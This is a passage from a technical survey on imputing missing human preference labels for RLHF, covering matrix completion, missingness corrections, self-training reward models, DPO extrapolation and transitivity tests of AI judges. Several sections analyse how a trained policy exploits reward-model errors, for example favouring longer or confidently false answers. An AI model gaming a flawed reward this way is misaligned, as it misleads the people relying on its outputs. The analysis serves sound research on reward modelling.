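Researchers formalise the second condition as incoherence. If $U$ is the space spanned by the table's columns and $P_U$ the projection onto it, the coherence is

$$\mu(U) = \frac{n}{r} \max_i \|P_U \mathbf{e}_i\|^2,$$

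where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a column with a 1 in row $i$ and zeros elsewhere. It runs from 1, when all rows matter equally, to $n/r$, when some row has a factor to itself. The more coherent a table is, the more cells the guarantee requires. These conditions remain standard: *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) restates them, and its initial experiments use artificial low-rank tables with cells deleted completely at random.

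The usual preference datasets fall far short of these requirements. A table with $n_1$ people, $n_2$ pairs and $r$ factors has $(n_1 + n_2 - r)\,r$ free parameters. HH-RLHF has 115 annotators and 169,352 comparisons. If each comparison gets its own column, even a single factor takes 169,466 free parameters, more than there are votes. Each column then has only one vote, which is used up in estimating that column's own factor, leaving nothing for predicting other people's choices. MultiPref does better, with four judgments per pair and 41,844 in all, but four factors would need 42,736 free parameters. Because the judgments are also noisy, in practice it might support one or two factors.

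The count improves when many people judge the same short list of items, as in the public consultations covered later. It also improves when a model describes people and answers by known features instead of learning a separate list for each. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute a person's score for an answer as

$$r = \mathbf{x}^{\top} \Theta\, \phi,$$

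where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the person's traits, such as age and education, $\phi$ lists features that a language model extracts from the prompt and answer, and $\Theta$ is a table of low rank that links them. With 20 traits and 4,096 text features, an unrestricted $\Theta$ has 81,920 entries, but at rank 3 it takes at most 12,348 numbers to describe. The number does not grow with the number of people or pairs, so the model can impute a preference for a person who has never voted. The price is that two people with the same recorded traits always get the same label.

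Lee and colleagues also consider models that serve different people from those who gave the feedback, such as a model trained on college students' votes and used by preschool children. Their method lowers an answer's estimated reward when the data leave that estimate uncertain, so that the policy avoids answers whose high scores rest on little evidence.

### CURATRON step by step

CURATRON, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, works on a table of answers against answers:

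1. For each pair that people compared, average the votes to get the share that prefers the first answer. Put one minus that share in the mirror cell.
2. Convert the shares to log-odds, so that under Bradley-Terry the true table has rank 2.
3. Fill the empty cells with OptSpace, an algorithm from the line of work that includes *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries* (2009). It extracts the strongest factors from the incomplete table as a first guess, then adjusts them step by step to fit the known cells.
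4. Apply robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), which splits the filled table into a low-rank part and a sparse part with only a few non-zero cells. Keep the low-rank part and treat the sparse part as corruption.
5. Convert the log-odds back to probabilities, count how many rivals each answer beats, and sort the answers by that count.

The second step rules out most public datasets, because a pair with only one vote has a share of 0 or 1 and therefore infinite log-odds. A developer could shrink such shares towards one half, but the numbers in the table would then depend heavily on the amount of shrinkage.

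Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final ranking is close to the true one under Bradley-Terry if people compare on the order of $n \log n$ randomly chosen pairs. For 15 answers, that is about 41 of 105 pairs before constants. The theorem also requires people to compare each of those pairs many times. The number of votes per pair must be at least

$$K \ge \frac{c\,n^4}{\Delta_w},$$

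where $\Delta_w$ is the smallest gap between any two scores and $c$ is a constant. For 15 answers, $n^4$ is 50,625, so 41 pairs would take about two million votes before constants. The division by $\Delta_w$ makes this worse. If all 15 scores lie between 0 and 1, as in the test described below, two of them must be within 1/14 of each other, and the requirement rises to at least 708,750 votes per pair. If two answers tie, it is infinite.

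These are sufficient conditions, and the algorithm may well work with far fewer votes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery at the scale of real datasets, and quoting only the $n \log n$ part would make the number of votes the proof requires seem much smaller than it is.

### The recovery test

Nguyen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 15 answers to the Hawaii prompt, deleting cells at random and running it five times. Averaged over those runs, it achieved exact recovery from about 60 percent of the 105 pairs. An earlier workshop version of the paper reported 50 to 55 percent.

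The result confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. It can't show whether human preferences satisfy those assumptions, because the table was computed from GPT-4's ratings using the Bradley-Terry formula, which guarantees rank 2.

The 60 percent figure is also unimpressive. When every known log-odds is exact, as it was here, adding log-odds along chains of pairs recovers the whole table from any set of pairs that links all 15 answers. A random 30 percent of the pairs links all 15 about nine times in ten. The algorithm needs more pairs because it searches among all tables of rank 2, or close to it, and doesn't use the fact that one of the two factors is constant.

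An addition to the method supports this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues added 15 imaginary bad answers, such as blank or nonsensical text, and assumed that each real answer would beat each of them 73.1 percent of the time. The algorithm then recovered the table with 70 percent of the real pairs missing, because the added columns have the same value for every real answer and effectively give it the constant factor. No one judged these added pairs either, so the improvement comes from a further assumption about preferences.

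The case for CURATRON is stronger when some votes are malicious, because simple addition would spread a false value along every chain that uses it. With no cells missing and 10 percent corrupted, the algorithm again recovered the table exactly. With 10 percent missing and another 10 percent corrupted, the error was about 1 percent. These results again far exceed what the theory guarantees. For complete tables, the proof allows fewer than $n/1024$ corrupted cells per row at best, so it covers no corruption until a prompt has more than 1,024 answers. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on repaired data, an experiment that belongs with the other training results.

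Robust PCA can remove real preferences along with corruption, because it classifies a cell as corrupt when the cell departs from the pattern in the rest of the table, whatever the annotator's motive. Suppose most annotators rank answers by clarity, but the pairs that involve a religious answer happen to go to annotators who care about faith. Their votes would stand out in a few cells, just as an attack would, and the algorithm could replace them with what the majority pattern predicts.

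Nguyen and colleagues warn that their methods may filter out minority groups by mistaking them for outliers or adversaries. They note that the software records which cells it changed, so developers can review those cells and take the minority's preferences into account. That helps only if someone reviews the cells and can tell a minority from an attacker, which is difficult without knowing who voted. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods are limited by assuming a single underlying ranking. They suggest first separating the data into groups with different rankings, then repairing each group's table separately.

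### When judgments are missing for a reason

All the guarantees above assume that the gaps are random. Suppose instead that 40 percent of people prefer the first answer in a pair, but those who do are four times as likely to record a vote. The true odds are 2 to 3, but the recorded odds are 8 to 3, so 73 percent of the recorded votes favour the less popular answer. Collecting more votes in the same way would reduce the noise in this figure but not the bias. Matrix completion fits its factors to these distorted votes, so it carries the error into cells that nobody judged.

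Missing preferences are easier to recover when recorded information explains why cells are missing. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, correct for the fact that people can compare only items they have come across. They estimate the chance $\pi_j$ that a person comes across item $j$, take $\pi_j \pi_k$ as the chance of observing a comparison between $j$ and $k$, and weight each observed comparison by $1/(\pi_j \pi_k)$. If two popular items each have a 50 percent chance, their comparison gets a weight of 4. If two obscure items each have a 10 percent chance, their comparison gets a weight of 100. On average, the weights restore the balance between popular and obscure items, but a few odd votes on obscure items can sway the result.

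Chen and colleagues applied the method to 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online wine shop. They counted a customer as preferring every category of wine that the customer had bought to every category that the customer had not. The model combined hidden factors with known attributes (region, grape and price), and the test was to predict which new categories a customer would buy next. The table shows the average share of those purchases that appeared in a list of ten recommendations:

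| Method | Share of new purchases in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Most popular categories, same list for everyone | 7.6% |
| Hidden factors and attributes | 9.1% |
| Attributes only | 3.8% |
| Hidden factors only | 3.4% |

The version with only hidden factors is the closest to pure matrix completion, and it did less than half as well as recommending the same popular wines to everyone. Hidden factors seem to work poorly without known attributes when the data are this sparse. The test provides little evidence about the correction itself, because it did not include the full model without weights. A customer who never bought a Burgundy may not have noticed it, so many of the recorded "preferences" are themselves guesses.

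*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) provides further evidence that such corrections can work. Researchers hid some of the human ratings in a set of conversations, with a probability that depended on recorded features such as the text, and then estimated the average rating. A plain average of the remaining ratings was biased, but a doubly robust estimate came closer to the truth. This kind of estimate combines a model of the ratings with a model of which ratings are missing, and only one of the two has to be right. The researchers also had to account for similarities between messages in the same conversation, because treating the messages as independent made the error bars too narrow to include the true value.

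Corrections are harder when the judgment itself affects whether it is missing. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (Yuanhong A, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who skip films they expect to dislike. Its method assumes that the chance of observing a cell is a constant for that cell times an unknown function of the cell's value, and that this function is the same throughout the table. In the example above, the function multiplies the odds by four in every cell, which adds 1.39 to every log-odds and leaves the difference in log-odds between any two cells unchanged. The method learns only from differences between observed cells in the same row or column, so it never needs to estimate the function.

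In simulations, the method was much more accurate than methods that ignore this kind of missingness, and about as accurate as an earlier correction that takes far longer to run. However, it can recover the table only up to an unknown constant. This does no harm for film ratings, because adding the same number to every cell doesn't change which film a person would like best. In a table of people against pairs, the constant matters because the sign of a cell determines which answer gets the label. A shift of this kind, by 1.39, turned 40 percent into 73 percent. To determine the constant, a developer would need some pairs that every annotator had to judge.

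Two papers relax the condition that gaps be random. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) treats the pattern of observed and missing cells as a second table of low rank, assuming that a few hidden attributes govern both what people think and what they respond to. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) treats each missing cell as a question about cause and effect, and estimates what the outcome would have been if someone had observed it. It extends synthetic controls, a method from economics that predicts one case from a weighted mix of others, much as Ema's row came from Ana's and Dev's. Both papers keep the condition on hidden factors, because they still assume that the underlying preferences have low rank.

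The problem is most severe when developers rely on what users do instead of asking them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying an answer. Users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they like it. The method estimates two probabilities for each answer, that the user liked it and that the user would act on an opinion, and uses both to interpret cases where the user does nothing. Suppose the model initially estimates a 70 percent chance that a user liked an answer, and the user doesn't copy it. The estimate falls only to 68 percent if users act on their opinions 10 percent of the time in that setting, but to 32 percent if they act 80 percent of the time.

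Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if these estimates are correct, and report more accurate reward models in tests where they simulated the missing feedback. But the estimates are hard to get right. A copying rate of 7 percent could mean that 70 percent of users like an answer and 10 percent of those copy it, or that 10 percent like it and 70 percent of those copy it. Clicks alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the method depends on the structure of its model or on outside evidence. The review *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that hidden influences are especially damaging to preference learning when annotations are missing not at random.

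## How a reward model labels new pairs, and how its errors reach the policy

Unlike transitivity and matrix completion, a reward model can label any pair, including two answers to a prompt no annotator has seen. It also produces a label when the human judgments give it little or no basis for one, and a policy trained on its scores can magnify its mistakes.

### The self-training loop

In self-training, a reward model trains on labels that it, or an earlier version of it, assigned. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, run the loop as follows:

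1. Train the model on the pairs that people judged.
2. For each unjudged pair, predict which answer people would prefer, and how probable that preference is.
3. Keep the label if its probability is at least 0.8. Otherwise leave the pair unlabelled for now.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the kept labels together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and label the whole unjudged pool afresh.

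Their main version takes two answers together as input, but the loop works the same way with scores. Under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. The number of kept labels usually grows as the model becomes more confident. For one of their models, imputed labels made up 43.5 percent of the training data in the first round and 56.9 percent in the second.

He and colleagues include the threshold because training on every predicted label would leave the model no better than before, since those labels only repeat its own predictions. If a developer records the predicted probability as the label, training on that pair changes nothing because the loss is already at its minimum. If the developer instead records which response the model scored higher, training only widens the gap between the two scores, whether or not the prediction is right.

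Labels on easy pairs may still help with harder ones if the model's assumptions are imperfect. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a related method in which a more flexible preference model labels fresh answers for a simpler reward model, with a correction for bias. They prove that this reduces error when the simpler model's assumptions are wrong. When the assumptions are right, the method brings no gain in large samples, much as labels implied by transitivity add no information under Bradley-Terry.

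The threshold removes low-confidence labels but keeps high-confidence mistakes, because it depends only on the model's own probability. If the probabilities are accurate on average and the kept labels have a mean confidence of 90 percent, 10,000 of every 100,000 kept labels are wrong. Many of these errors are likely to share a cause, such as overrating long answers, and the next round trains on them as if people had provided the labels. In *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), a second model also writes a rationale for each imputed label, so a wrong label can enter training with a rationale that supports it.

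*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar problem for questions with a correct answer. A model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains on pairs in which an answer that matches the majority is preferred to one that doesn't. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 60 percent of the time on one question and 40 percent on another. With 33 attempts, the majority is right about 88 percent of the time on the first question and wrong about 88 percent of the time on the second. With 201 attempts, both figures exceed 99 percent. More attempts reduce the effect of chance, which makes the label for the second question more reliably wrong.

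Training then strengthens the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels as the main cause of collapse in this kind of training.

A stricter filter compares several reward models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, train three of them for simulated robots and keep a label only if their average confidence is high and their predictions are close together. They prove that, with high probability, the model's expected loss on new pairs is at most

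$$\text{training loss} + \eta\,\Omega + \text{complexity} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l + N_u)}}$$

Here $\eta$ bounds the share of imputed labels that are wrong, $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, "complexity" measures how flexible the model is, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $N_l$ and $N_u$ count the human and imputed labels. Adding imputed labels shrinks the last term but not $\eta\,\Omega$. If $\eta$ is 5 percent and $\Omega$ is 3, then $\eta\,\Omega$ is 0.15, which is substantial when a model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

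Stricter thresholds reduce $\eta$, but Liu and colleagues warn that they also narrow the range of the training data. The bound doesn't account for this narrowing because it assumes the kept pairs are typical of the pairs that matter, even though the filter selected them for being easy.

Self-training can also fill gaps in individual users' preferences. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a shared pool of single answers and imputes whether each user would like each one. Bradley-Terry scores can't be used for this directly, because the loss constrains only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the chosen answer to the second.

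PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each judged pair towards zero. Full centring would give both pairs scores of 0.5 and −0.5. PerSPL then estimates how likely each user is to choose an answer with a given score, so two users can get opposite labels for the same answer. However, the scores are comparable partly by assumption, since centring pushes one answer below zero even when both answers to a prompt are excellent.

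### When human judgments leave a label undetermined

Some of a reward model's labels depend on choices that the human data can't settle. Suppose the model scores an answer by its quality $q$ and length $\ell$:

$$r = w_q\, q + w_\ell\, \ell$$

Suppose that in every pair people judged, the better answer was one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. The score gap is then always $w_q + w_\ell$. If people chose the better answer 88 percent of the time, the data fix this sum at 2 but don't determine the individual weights. When the model labels a new pair in which the better answer is one unit higher in quality but one unit shorter, the gap is $w_q - w_\ell$, which can be anything from −2 to 2 even if neither weight is negative.

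| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Judged pairs: chance of preferring the better, longer answer | New pair: chance of preferring the better, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 88% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Every row fits the human judgments equally well. Testing on held-out pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the rows either, and more votes on such pairs would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

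Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, use an error measure that makes the problem visible. For estimated weights $\hat\theta$, true weights $\theta^*$ and pairs of answers with features $x_{0,i}$ and $x_{1,i}$, it is

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*,\; x_{0,i} - x_{1,i} \big\rangle^2$$

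The measure counts an error only along directions in which the compared answers differ. In the example, every judged pair has a difference of (1, 1). If the true weights are (2, 0) and the estimate is (0, 2), the errors cancel in every judged pair and the measured error is zero. The new pair has a difference of (1, −1), so its score gap is wrong by 4 points.

The choice of weights must then depend on something other than the judgments. A penalty on large squared weights would give (1, 1). Yao and colleagues prove that assuming only a few features matter can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, but that assumption doesn't favor either (2, 0) or (0, 2), because each uses one feature.

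The confidence threshold doesn't filter out this error. A model with weights of 0.3 and 1.7 gives the longer, worse answer a probability of 80.2 percent, so the label passes a threshold of 0.8. The next round's training data include pairs in which the better answer is shorter, but the model supplied all their labels, so retraining treats the model's arbitrary weights as evidence. Human votes on a few dozen such pairs would be far more useful. If 73 percent of the votes favoured the better, shorter answer, the weights would have to be close to 1.5 and 0.5.

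Real reward models can also have similar accuracy on familiar test pairs but often disagree about new answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using the same data and changing only the random seeds. On familiar summarising and dialogue data, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

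### From a score error to the policy

The policy that RLHF aims for multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the reward model's score for answer $y$ is too high by $e(y)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy trained on those scores and $\pi^*$ the policy that the true scores would give. For any two answers, the rescaling cancels, which leaves

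$$\frac{\hat\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} \; \exp\!\left(\frac{e(y_1) - e(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

An error that both answers share has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities, but a difference between their errors changes that ratio exponentially. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a difference of 0.3, the ratio changes by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Two equally good answers that the reference model writes equally often would end up with shares of 95 and 5 percent. The same difference shifts a predicted preference only from 50 to 57 percent, which an accuracy test could easily miss. The factor would be 1.35 at $\beta = 1$ and about 400 at $\beta = 0.05$.

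Under Bradley-Terry, the exponential of the score gap is the odds that people prefer one answer to the other, and the policy raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 here. Suppose 20 people split evenly between A and B, and a developer adds four imputed labels for A. If the reward model fits all 24 labels, the odds rise from 1 to 14/10. Since $1.4^{10}$ is about 29, a policy that should write both answers equally often will write A 29 times as often as B. This assumes that training reaches the optimum, and stopping earlier reduces the effect.

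Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose that 10 percent of labels, chosen at random, are reversed. A preference of 88 percent then looks like one of 80 percent, and the score gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4, but the order is still right, and two equally popular answers still get equal scores. Now suppose that only 5 percent of labels are wrong, but all of them favour the longer of two equally popular answers that differ by one unit of length. The longer answer appears to win 55 percent of the time, which gives length a weight of 0.2 per unit. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra unit of length multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4, and three units multiply them by about 400.

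Random errors in the scores of individual answers don't average out completely, because training raises the probability of answers that scored too high by chance. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and independent of quality, the policy's answers have an average error of $s^2/\beta$. For $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward model therefore overstates the policy's quality by 0.1 points on average. In this idealised case the answers get no worse, because scores that are too high by chance are as common among bad answers as among good ones, but the policy drifts needlessly from the reference model.

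A systematic error can make the answers worse because it rewards a feature that the policy can readily produce. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as a weighted sum of what people accept and a spurious feature. In one of its examples, optimising this reward makes people accept fewer answers, even though the reward predicted their judgments well in the training data. In the length example, a policy trained with weights of 0.3 and 1.7 would write the longer, worse answer about 1.2 million times as often as the shorter, better one, if both were equally likely before training.

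Using several reward models together helps only with errors that differ between them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it, because the models sometimes all made the same mistake.

### Answers unlike those people judged

Training also changes which errors matter. Suppose that 1 percent of the reference model's answers contain a confident falsehood, and that the reward model scores these half a point too high and all others correctly. If all answers have the same true score, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the overrated ones by $e^5$, or about 148, and their share rises to 60 percent. The average error rises from 0.005 points on the reference model's answers to 0.3 on the policy's.

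*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised policy's answers. Liu and colleagues include a similar ratio, which is 60 in this example, in their guarantee for the trained policy. Their bound on the harm from reward errors grows with this ratio.

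Theorists describe the protection against such growth as coverage, meaning how far the human-judged data span what the policy can produce. If people judged answers drawn from a distribution $\mu$ and the policy writes answers from $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e(y)^2\big] \;\le\; C \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[e(y)^2\big], \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

If $C$ is small, a reward model that is accurate on the judged data must also be fairly accurate on the policy's answers. If the policy writes something that $\mu$ never contains, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise states that, in general, no algorithm learning from fixed data can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data unless the data cover the best policy.

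In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) distinguish two conditions. Global coverage requires $C$ to be bounded for every possible policy, which in effect means the reference model must give every possible answer some minimum probability. Local coverage requires $C$ to be bounded only for policies within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the reference model. They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model, because the drift penalty keeps the policy within a divergence of $2R/\beta$ if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$.

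That limit can be very loose. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy could make an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as it was. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage constant can be very large even when the divergence is bounded, so local coverage protects the policy only if the constant is reasonably small.

Collecting new judgments as the policy changes improves coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with learning only from judgments on the initial policy's answers. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $C/\varepsilon^2$ with the fixed data, but like $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when each round adds judgments on the current policy's answers. For an error of 0.01, these are $10{,}000\,C$ and $4.6\,C$, ignoring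 other constants. Each round brings the policy closer to its target, which makes the next comparisons more informative.

The proof assumes that the labels in every round follow people's true preferences. If a reward model labels the new answers instead, the dataset includes answers from the current policy, but its human judgments are still about the old answers.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by features, so coverage can be good without people judging every answer. The judged answers have to vary in every direction in which the target policy's answers vary. A thousand pairs in which quality and length always rise together don't meet this requirement, but a much smaller set can if it also includes some better but shorter answers.

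### How DPO extrapolates

A developer can also label new pairs with the implicit score that a DPO-trained policy gives each answer, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *DeDPO* (2026) does this for image generators. It discards predictions close to 50 percent and uses versions of the images with different amounts of noise, so that the model doesn't just confirm its own prediction from the same input.

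With $\beta = 0.1$, a label reaches 80 percent confidence only if training has changed the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of $4^{10}$, about one million. Small changes per word can produce this factor, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its words. For 200-word answers, an average change of about 7 percent per word is enough.

DPO's loss includes only the answers in the dataset, so it can leave the probabilities of other answers unconstrained. Suppose the reference model writes A and B 49.5 percent of the time each and C 1 percent of the time, and that people compared only A with B and split evenly. A policy that writes A and B 25 percent of the time each and C 50 percent of the time has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the ratio of A to B is unchanged. RLHF would penalise the shift towards C, because it measures drift from the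 reference model on the answers the policy itself writes.

Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a DPO policy can closely fit the true rewards on the reference model's answers and still do arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective. They propose adding a penalty for drifting from the reference model, computed on the policy's own answers, which requires no new labels.

Developers often see DPO lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers, so other answers must gain probability. Song and colleagues used simulations to study when this is desirable. In one test, 16 shared features described 100 answers, and the data contained 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among those 50. In another test, 500 answers had no features in common, and the comparisons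 covered only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality. Language models share features between answers, so their extrapolation has some basis, but its quality depends on whether the judged answers span the relevant features.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF when either the reward model or the policy is too limited. If no available reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If the policy is the limited one, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. With unlimited data and neither model limited, both methods reach the same policy.

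When data are scarce, a separate reward model can be more accurate than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce the error to roughly $k \log d / n$. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about 50 times smaller, ignoring constants. A developer with few human judgments may therefore get better labels from a separate reward model than from a DPO policy, provided the reward depends on only a few features and the judged pairs vary in all of them.

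## Tests of imputed preferences against judgments people gave

The most direct way to test an imputed label is to hide a known judgment, predict it from the remaining data and compare the two. Researchers have run versions of this test for all three ways of filling gaps, although many used judgments from an AI model or a simulated user instead of a person.

### How often judgments form a cycle

Testing transitivity takes only three judgments, one for each pair of three answers. The tester hides one judgment and, if the other two form a chain, checks whether the label they imply matches the hidden one. It fails to match exactly when the three judgments form a cycle.

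*LFQA-HP-1M* tested whether AI judges of long answers were transitive, and found that GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7 percent of the time, Llama-4-Scout 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5-flash 15.3 percent. The test treats a triple of answers as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't then complete a cycle. The rates are probably shares of the testable triples. If so, they are also the rates at which a label implied by the first two comparisons would contradict the judge's own choice in the third.

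Cycles become more common as answers get closer in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took answers to the same instructions from three models at a time and had an AI judge compare each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98 percent of triples were non-transitive when the three models differed widely in quality, and 8.45 percent when all three were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate stayed between 21 and 23 percent whatever the gaps, close to the 25 percent that tossing a coin for each pair would produce.

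These are shares of all triples, which makes transitivity look safer than it is. In a cycle, any two of the judgments form a chain that predicts the third wrongly. In a consistent triple, only hiding the comparison between the best and worst answers leaves a chain, so just one hidden judgment in three can be predicted at all. If a share $c$ of triples are cycles and there are no ties, the share of implied labels that are wrong is

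$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/3} = \frac{3c}{1+2c}$$

For GPT-4-Turbo, this gives 11 percent when the gaps are large and 22 percent when they are small. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it gives about 45 percent.

Noise can produce cycles, so a high cycle rate doesn't prove that a judge has cyclic preferences. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and the judge prefers A to B and B to C with the same probability. If that probability is 90 percent, 2 percent of triples form a cycle. At 70 percent, 15 percent do, and at 50 percent, 25 percent do. The direction of the cycles is more informative, because under Bradley-Terry A over B over C over A is exactly as likely as the reverse. If a judge's cycles run mostly in one direction, no single score per option can represent its preferences.

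Averaging removes much of this noise. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the win rates of 20 models when they combined the judgments across all instructions, though a few appeared when they judged each pair only once, in a random order. Transitivity is therefore a safer assumption when comparing models overall than when comparing two particular answers.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher non-transitivity figure of 67.96 percent for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. They measured the share of answers that belong to a loop of preferences, and counted ties as links in the loop. For example, if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three answers count. The measure is different from the share of triples that form a cycle, so the two figures can't be compared.

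None of these rates describes people, and the human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M* can't provide a comparable figure, because at least 95 percent of them come from a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. That dataset treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. The preferred comment therefore always has the higher score, so these preferences can't form a cycle, however inconsistent the voters were. Rankings can't contain cycles either, which rules out the sushi data and the rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. HH-RLHF has only two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

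Measuring a human rate requires the same person to judge all three pairs separately, because votes pooled from different people can form cycles even when each person is consistent.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4o produced cycles less than a third as often as Gemini, but it matched the human label only slightly more often, 69.4 percent of the time compared with 68.3. A simple formula that weighs nine measures of answer quality, and so can't produce a cycle, also reached 68.3 percent. Yu and colleagues tried to improve a smaller judge by training it without the roughly 20 percent of comparisons that conflicted with a transitive order. The share of answers caught in cycles fell from 64.3 to 50.5 percent, but agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

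### Three ways to describe a person

Personalised reward models predict what a given person would have chosen, which fills gaps where that person gave no judgment. Three recent methods, PAL, LoRe and CoPL, assume, as matrix completion does, that people's tastes overlap enough to work out from a few comparisons how a new person's tastes relate to other people's.

PAL, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, places answers and people on the same map. Each person has an ideal point, and the closer an answer is to it, the more that person likes the answer. To avoid learning every ideal point from scratch, PAL builds person $i$'s point $a_i$ as a weighted average of $K$ shared prototypes:

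$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = h\big(\|f(y_2) - f(a_i)\|^2 - \|f(y_1) - f(a_i)\|^2\big)$$

The weights $w_{ik}$ are nonnegative and sum to one, $f$ is the learned map, and $h$ turns a difference in distance into a probability. For a new person, PAL learns only the $K$ weights. PAL fits people poorly if their tastes lie outside the region between the prototypes, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

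A proof for a simple linear version shows that the number of comparisons a new person must make grows with $K$, not with the length of the list of numbers that describes each answer. But the guarantee also requires data from enough other people to learn the map. If 1,000 numbers describe each answer, that means on the order of a million people, ignoring constant factors.

LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, uses $B$ shared reward functions in place of a map. Each function scores every answer, and a person's own score is a weighted average:

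$$r_i(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top} R(x,y)$$

Suppose one function rewards detail and another rewards brevity. A long answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short answer scores 0 for detail and 1 for brevity. Someone who weights the two equally gives the long answer 1 point and the short one 0.5. Someone who puts 80 percent of the weight on brevity gives the long answer 0.4 and the short one 0.8, so the imputed label switches to favor the short answer. With only one function, an answer gets the same score from everyone, and LoRe becomes an ordinary reward model.

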